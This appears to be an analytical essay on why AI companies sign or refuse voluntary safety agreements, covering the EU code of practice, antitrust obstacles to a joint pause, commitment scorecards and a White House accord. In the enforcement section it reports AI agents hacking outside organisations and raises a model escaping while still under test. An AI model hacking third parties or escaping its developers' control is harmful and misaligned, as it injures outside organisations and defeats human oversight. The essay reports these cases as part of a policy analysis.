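The code's three chapters correspond to these duties. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, the copyright chapter explains how to set up a policy that complies with EU law, and the safety and security chapter describes how to manage the risks of the most advanced models. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to compliance only for that subject, so it can consider each chapter separately.

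A menu like this can bring in companies that would reject the whole package, but companies that would have accepted the whole package may then commit to less. The numbers below are invented.

| Value of signing | Transparency | Copyright | Safety | Whole package | What it signs from a menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | −4 | 2 | −1 | Transparency and safety |
| Company B | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | Transparency and safety |

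Without a menu, A signs nothing and B signs everything. With one, A signs two chapters and B drops the third.

The EU seems to have lost little by letting companies sign only some chapters. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories and only one partial signatory, xAI. Most companies either found every chapter worth signing or didn't want to be seen leaving some out.

xAI signed the safety and security chapter and has to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means. A company that mainly wanted to free-ride would have done the opposite, since safety is the part of the code that benefits outsiders most. xAI's choice makes more sense if documenting its models and following the code on copyright looked more expensive than managing risks that the Act would require it to manage anyway.

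Meta could also have signed only some chapters of the EU's AI code of practice. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out that Meta refused even after the Commission had confirmed that this was allowed. An objection to a single chapter, such as the one on copyright, is therefore not enough to explain its decision.

### Meta's reasons and the other companies' choices

When Joel Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign the code, he said it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Kroet). He also said Meta shared other businesses' concern that European rules would throttle frontier AI in Europe and hold back companies that wanted to build on it.

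Both legal reasons fit the participation condition. Measures that go beyond the Act add compliance costs that a company can avoid by not signing. Uncertainty matters because a company that can't tell what a commitment requires may break it by accident. If signing raised the chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point, the €30 million benefit in the example would become a cost.

The Commission denies that the code goes beyond the Act, but the complaint about uncertainty has some support. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), which came out 15 months after the code, examines the safety chapter's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It finds that the measure on defining and allocating those responsibilities needs the most clarification. However, a company doesn't escape uncertainty by staying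 out. The Act is less specific than the code, so a non-signatory has to guess what will satisfy the AI Office, and a gap analysis would compare the company's practices with the same unclear text in the code.

Kaplan's concern about AI development in Europe fits the participation condition less well. Meta's signature would have had little effect on that development, because the Act applies either way. Kaplan cited the "Stop the Clock" petition, in which more than 40 large businesses asked for a pause in implementing the rules, so he was probably objecting to the law itself. Refusing to sign was a conspicuous way to object. The participation condition has no term for the political value of a refusal, which may have been large for Meta.

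Opposition to the law doesn't fully explain who signs the code either. Jackson (2025) reported in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that a group representing Apple, Google and Meta, along with several European companies, had urged the EU to postpone the Act by at least two years. After the EU refused, Google signed the code, but another company that had lobbied for the delay declined.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed all three chapters. Easier compliance is a plausible reason for all of them, especially those that already had safety frameworks and so had relatively little to add.

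No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Staying off it doesn't exempt them from the Act if they offer their models in the EU. They may earn too little in Europe for simpler paperwork to matter, or doubt that the Commission could collect a fine from a company with few assets there. These are guesses. A general refusal to join agreements that Western governments organize is a less likely explanation, at least for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed the Seoul commitments.

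### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. She said others received no questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

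More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. The Commission wrote to those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't reply.

Virkkunen's account is consistent with lighter treatment for companies that cooperate, but cooperating isn't the same as signing. She did not name the companies that received questions, so outsiders can't check whether non-signatories received more of them, as the Commission had warned they might.

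Signing has not spared OpenAI or Anthropic from regulatory scrutiny. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies, which are full signatories, over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked them how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Incidents this serious would attract a regulator's attention whether or not the companies had signed, so the benefits of signing probably apply mostly to routine supervision.

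Euronews also asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes while a company is still testing it. If the Act doesn't, a developer has less to fear from the Commission at that stage, and voluntary commitments matter more.

Under a draft procedure described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. But the threat of a fine matters little if nobody detects the breach. The newsletter also covered an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations and to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market.

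Enforcement had not changed any leading developer's position by September. Meta still had not signed, and xAI had still signed only one chapter. The number of full signatories had fallen from 28 in April to 21, after eight little-known names disappeared from the list and one was added. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but the list doesn't show whether these eight did.

A company may need more than a few weeks to reverse a public refusal to sign the code. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If so, the code is becoming the standard for everyone. Meta would then avoid very little by refusing to sign, because the safety rules would apply to it anyway.

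### Why a joint pause may be illegal in the United States

American law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to pause together. Such an agreement would require a company to stop work when a rival's model fails a test, which the EU code does not require of its signatories. Felstead (2026) examined this legal problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after Anthropic's June statement about a verifiable pause.

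Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, because customers with less to choose from usually pay more or get less. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

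A safety justification might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition benefits the public, so a defendant can't easily argue that competition itself is the danger.

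Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider that the company could face years of litigation, class actions, damages of three times the actual loss, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. These risks can deter companies from joining an agreement even if the courts would eventually uphold it.

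### From separate decisions to a binding agreement

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing in 2023. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer stops working on it. Other developers are then told and pause work on similar models. They all resume once they understand the danger and have reduced it enough to meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compared several versions of the scheme and found that stronger commitments carry more legal risk.

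| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk | Why it might fail or hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals are free to carry on |
| Shared auditor | Each developer has its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | The auditor can check that everyone has stopped |
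| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se | Members can check compliance and punish breaches |

A statute requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would avoid most of the problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with one another. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

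Without a statute, a coalition faces a dilemma. To make a pause hold, its members need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, verification and consequences for breaking the agreement. Felstead points out that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

The example of fines from the discussion of secrecy shows how legal risk can undermine a coalition. In that example, joining was worth 12.5 to an honest developer before any fines. Inspectors caught half of all cheats and wrongly punished 10 percent of honest members. A fine had to exceed 31 to deter cheating. Now suppose customers could prove a loss of 5 for each member, which a court would triple to 15. The chances of losing in court are invented.

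| Chance of losing in court | Value of joining, before fines | Highest fine an honest developer would accept | Does any fine work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 125 | Yes |
| 50% | 5 | 50 | Yes |
| 70% | 2 | 20 | No |
| 90% | −1 | None | No |

If the chance of losing in court were 70 percent, a fine could work only if inspectors caught about 73 percent of cheats instead of half. But closer inspection would give plaintiffs more evidence, which could raise the chance of losing further. A developer that had refused to join would owe no damages, whatever the court decided.

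### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argued that the essay and the other leaders' same-day replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They also cited the employees' statement from July as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

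The plaintiffs object to the companies restraining themselves collectively, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by its own choice, or to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

The replies to Amodei were too vague to be of much use as commitments, but their vagueness should also make it harder for the plaintiffs to prove an agreement. A promise to halve the pace of training once three named rivals had verifiably done so would have been far more useful to a coalition as a commitment, and to the plaintiffs as evidence.

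The companies' statements may therefore be vague because they had no intention of slowing down together, or because their lawyers had told them not to be specific. Clearer legal protection would help to distinguish these explanations, since a company held back only by its lawyers should then be willing to make a firmer promise.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate without legal risk. Altman disagreed that they had to wait for one, writing on 14 September that OpenAI did not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation to begin the work" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). OpenAI had started writing safety cases, structured arguments that something is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly.

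Altman's statement is compatible with Felstead's analysis, because a company can write safety cases on its own. It can also delay its own training, as Anthropic did in November. The legal problem arises when the delay depends on what rivals have agreed to do. Altman was right that companies can begin without an exemption, but that doesn't mean they can safely agree to a joint pause without one.

Some lawyers think antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than the debate suggests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight. Most of the antitrust experts on a November panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed government guidance. One thought that a standard-setting organization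 could address safety concerns within existing law, which is encouraging for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, who are planning such a body. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

Several panelists favoured a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter could arrive much sooner than a statute and could limit what the companies do. It would reduce the legal risk, but customers and state governments could still sue. An American waiver also wouldn't protect the companies abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

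US officials have been suspicious of the companies' requests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building a barrier that protects a business from competitors. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

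A pause that bound only the leading developers would be a poor way to protect them from competition, because it would give everyone else time to catch up. It is more reasonable to suspect the leaders of seeking that protection if an antitrust exemption would also let them write rules for their competitors, or agree to release fewer models and charge more for them. A narrow exemption for pauses that an independent test triggers would be harder to abuse than the broad one the companies reportedly wanted.

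The Justice Department and the FTC are reconsidering their guidance on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. They opened a joint public inquiry in the first half of 2026, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July, and the experts on the Chamber's panel were still asking for guidance in November. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

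Felstead wants the new guidelines to specify when a pausing arrangement would fall under the rule of reason instead of being illegal per se. This would probably help the shared-auditor version most. Voluntary pauses already carry little legal risk, and a direct agreement between rivals to stop work would be hard to defend under either standard. An arrangement in which each developer deals only with an auditor is less clear-cut, so official guidance could determine whether a company's lawyers approve it.

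## Whether easy terms bring everyone in and change little

None of the five coalitions has asked members to accept anything nearly as demanding as an auditor with the power to stop their work. These light terms may be why so many developers have signed. If the terms are light enough, every developer can join and keep its promises without changing what it does.

### How much to ask of members

The six-developer game shows the trade-off between wide membership and demanding terms if membership has some value apart from safety, such as goodwill from a government. Suppose that each member must supply q units of safety, however many others sign. Supplying q units instead of 1 costs a developer (q² − 1)/2 and brings it q − 1 in extra safety, so its net cost is

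(q − 1)²/2

Suppose six developers value membership at 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 9. Each joins if membership is worth at least its net cost.

| Units required | Net cost to a member | Developers that join | Safety added | Total payoff for all six, before goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 73 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 64.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 45 |

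Asking for 3 units works best here, although one developer stays out. The terms that only three developers accept still add 50% more safety than the 2-unit terms that all six accept. Someone who judged the coalition by its membership and compliance could be satisfied with the first row, where all six developers sign and keep their promises but nothing changes.

The trade-off depends on everyone accepting the same terms, as Gilligan (2004) argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* If each developer in the example promised the largest whole number of units it would accept, all six would join and add 15 units, more than they would under any single standard. The Seoul commitments come close to this because each company sets its own thresholds. But a developer gets the same goodwill whether it promises 5 units or 1, so without outside pressure it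 will promise 1.

Depth also has several dimensions, according to *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013). A promise to publish a safety framework by a certain date is precise and cheap, while a promise not to develop a dangerous model is vague and could be very expensive. A company may accept one and refuse the other, so ranking agreements from easy to hard can mislead.

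### What good compliance can hide

By the 1990s a group of scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that governments should treat breaches as management problems and respond with clearer rules, technical help and more openness. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They argued that governments mostly choose to make treaties that require only modest changes from what they would have done anyway.

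Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals waste money. But the orchestras in her district may just have switched to easier music. Counting broken promises has the same flaw unless we also know how hard the promises were to keep.

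Harder promises also need stronger enforcement. If all six developers in the game supply 2 units, each earns 4.5 more than with no agreement, and one that cheats gains another 0.5. If they all supply 6 units, each earns 12.5 more, and one that cheats gains another 12.5. Moving from 2 units to 6 therefore nearly triples the benefit of the agreement but makes the gain from cheating 25 times as large. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of a two-period punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

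SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the total number of weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides had already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also strengthened the penalties for violations.

A shallow agreement can still be a first step toward a deeper one. The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and three years later its members agreed to phase them out. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states make shallower first agreements because their members want different things, but that this need not hold for follow-up agreements.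 Downs and colleagues themselves accepted that new technology, prices and ideas can make deeper cooperation possible without stronger enforcement.

Wide membership can also make deeper cooperation harder. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, argue that the world trade system did less to increase trade as more countries joined, because its members decide by consensus. A safety coalition that hopes to tighten its terms later should therefore settle early on who can block a change, because if every member can, the terms will tighten only as fast as the least willing member allows.

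### The chemical industry's experiment

The best-known test of an industry code without penalties comes from American chemical companies. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry worsened over the following years. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created the Responsible Care program and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

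In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

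Larger, better-known firms and those that made mostly chemicals joined more often. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Members also polluted more than similar firms that stayed out, and after the program began, they improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison could detect an effect only in the few firms that joined late or left early. They were therefore cautious about saying that the program slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

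The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. Progress sped up after 1990 among non-members, but not among members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the program drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also say membership may be a smoke screen, because it makes careful and careless firms look alike.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, revisited the question using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They tried to account for firms choosing whether to join by using factors that influence a parent company's decision but shouldn't directly affect pollution at individual plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both studies among those that consider voluntary pollution programs counterproductive at worst, and note that other researchers are just as convinced that such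 programs work.

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs penalties and well-informed outsiders to apply them. They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, which has twice passed its findings to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator shut down a plant. Like the nuclear companies, AI developers are few, but they compete much harder and have no comparable regulator behind their agreements.

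Responsible Care did become stricter. It has required independent certification of every participant since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping the program improve. So easy terms can become stricter, but this took about fifteen years, a very long time by the standards of AI.

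### How AI companies have scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent.

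*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough assessment of the Seoul commitments. It grades the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. In the table, a dash means the company did not sign the White House commitments.

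| Company | White House commitments: indicators met | Seoul commitments: framework score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Inflection | 37% | No framework |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| xAI | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | 10% |

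Among the other White House signatories, IBM scored 53 percent, Salesforce 50, and Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 37 each. Apple, which signed last, scored 13. The two columns use different scales, so a company's lower score in the second doesn't mean it took the Seoul commitments less seriously.

The White House signatories did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Each point required public evidence, so some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

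Companies scored highest on the promises that were easiest to keep. They averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many earned full scores because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. The scores for these easy promises are included in the 53 percent.

The Seoul frameworks were weakest on looking for new kinds of risk, where no company scored above 10 percent. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Most companies had plenty of room to improve by copying others, since a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

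Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a score of 18 percent does not mean that a company broke 82 percent of its promises.

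Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions to these frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shallow promises deepened with time. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64 percent of significant changes, and they left out weakenings more often than improvements. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

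The 75 percent figure may exaggerate the decline somewhat. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and gave small and large changes equal weight. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Still, the imbalance is large and gives little support to the hope that companies will tighten their promises without outside pressure.

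### Why these scores can't show what signing did

None of these studies can show how much of the companies' behaviour the agreements caused. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so they had no non-signatories for comparison. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other companies 41 percent, but the Forum admits only companies that already have frontier models and safety procedures. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September (69 against 45 percent). Wang and colleagues suspected this was because the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

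This distortion can be large. Suppose ten careful companies would score 70 and ten careless ones would score 40, whether or not they signed an agreement. If eight of the careful companies and two of the careless ones sign, signatories average 64 and non-signatories 46. The agreement appears to raise scores by 18 points even though it had no effect. The distortion was reversed in the chemical industry, where the dirtier firms joined, so a simple comparison of emissions would have made even a useful program look harmful.

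A better test would compare how much each company changed after signing with how much similar companies that didn't sign changed over the same period. King and Lenox could do this because American plants had been reporting emissions since 1987, before Responsible Care began. AI developers have no such common record, and there are few similar non-signers to compare them with because most frontier developers in the West have signed something.

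The timing of companies' safety frameworks suggests that the Seoul summit had a modest effect on what they published. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit, but most of the other companies did so only after promising to. Without the summit, some of them would probably have published later or not at all. The timing doesn't show whether they also tested their models any differently.

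### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of September 2026 is a good case for judging depth because it is only one page long and its first deadlines are close. It commits each company to putting technical controls on its frontier models, having an internal team monitor them, hiring an external auditor and having an independent board committee review compliance. The text contained no penalties or timetable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

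Zuckerberg's role began at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. He sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the idea for the accord came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who helped gather support among the lunch guests. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

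Even these light terms did not bring in everyone at the lunch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the text was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, since Nadella and Bezos were both there. Nadella runs Microsoft, but Bezos is no longer Amazon's chief executive, which might explain why he didn't commit the company on the spot.

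On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the deadlines are voluntary too. The first two columns below follow the White House's list as given in Stan's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The other two illustrate how a company could comply with little effort and what would be better evidence.

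| Deadline | Commitment | Cheapest way to comply | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team | A release that the team delayed or changed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract with a narrow scope | The auditor's access, its right to publish and a date for its first report |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Publish general aims | Dated steps that an outsider can check |
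| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write down current practice | A model that failed the standards and stayed unreleased |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Hold one meeting, or aim to | The members' names and what they required managers to change |

 The White House did not suggest the cheap ways of complying, but nothing in the accord rules them out.

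Hiring an auditor could add the most depth, because an outsider might find something a company would rather not publish. But the companies have set no deadline for the audits, and an auditor needs something definite to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three approaches, in which a reviewer grades a company's promises as written, turns them into a list of specific controls, or assesses how mature its procedures are. Grading vague promises as written leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation, so a list of controls would make a better first audit.

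The same commitment also requires more change from some signatories than from others. Stelling and colleagues scored how companies govern risk, including audits and board oversight, and gave Anthropic 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Nvidia 23, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google 12. Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices, so the accord requires little change from it. Google, Meta and xAI would have to change more, unless their practices in 2025 were better than their documents indicated. The internal team and the roadmap probably add little for any company.

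### Why a company signs one agreement and refuses another

Companies that made different choices about different agreements provide a rough test of four explanations: how burdensome the terms were, who wrote them, how much pressure the host government applied, and how strongly the company's leader believed in the risk.

| Explanation | Meta refused the EU code and signed the accord | xAI signed one chapter of the code and the accord | Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord |
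|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the terms | Fits | Could fit | Doesn't fit |
| Who wrote them | Fits | Doesn't fit | Could fit |
| Pressure from the host | Fits | Could fit | Doesn't fit |
| Leader's belief in the risk | Fits only if the belief changed | Fits | Doesn't fit easily |

How demanding each agreement is does not fully explain which companies signed. It seems to explain why Meta signed the accord, which is one page long and has no penalties, but not the EU code, which is detailed and enforced by a regulator. But Meta's safety framework scored slightly higher than those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed the code, so on safety, at least, Meta had no more work to do than they did. It also does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the lighter accord.

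Until someone measures xAI's costs, cost isn't a very useful explanation for its choices, because it could fit almost any of them. xAI's framework scored 5 percent on measures to reduce risk, the lowest of the twelve, so the safety chapter might have been especially expensive for it. But EU law required much of that work anyway, and a company with few procedures of its own might welcome ready-made ones.

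Who wrote the terms may explain Meta's choices at least as well as how demanding the terms were. Meta complained about a code that outside experts had written, but it signed an accord that Zuckerberg had drafted. Nvidia, whose chief executive helped with the accord, also stayed out of the code. However, Meta had earlier signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which governments organized, and four of its competitors signed Zuckerberg's text. It is also hard to separate who wrote the terms from how demanding they are, because whoever writes them can choose ones that their own company can meet.

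The White House probably did put pressure on companies to sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force, so companies had reason to sign whether they hoped to shape a future rule or prevent one. Nvidia also needs the administration's permission to export its best chips. But Microsoft and Amazon do a lot of business with the government too, and they didn't sign. Meta also refused to sign the EU's code, even though the EU could make it harder for Meta to operate there.

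Belief in the risk is the most natural explanation for xAI's decision to sign. Musk has warned about dangerous AI for years and endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, and xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. The company's later actions fit this explanation less well. An early draft of its framework contained specific danger thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. A leader's belief in the risk may lead a company to sign a commitment without changing how it works.

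Belief explains why Meta signed only if Zuckerberg became more worried in the fourteen months between the two decisions. That is possible, since AI agents broke into outside organizations during that time. It seems more likely that Meta signed because the terms were light, Zuckerberg had written them and the president was hosting the lunch. How much each of these reasons mattered is unknown.

Four yes-or-no factors can combine in sixteen ways, and five agreements are too few to separate their effects. The accord required little of its signers, was American and was written by an industry insider, so we can't tell from Meta's signature which of these mattered. Companies also watch one another, so the six that signed at one lunch did not decide independently. An American agreement with demanding terms, not written by an AI company, would be more revealing. If Meta signed it, pressure from the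 host or a real change of mind would look more important than easy terms or authorship.
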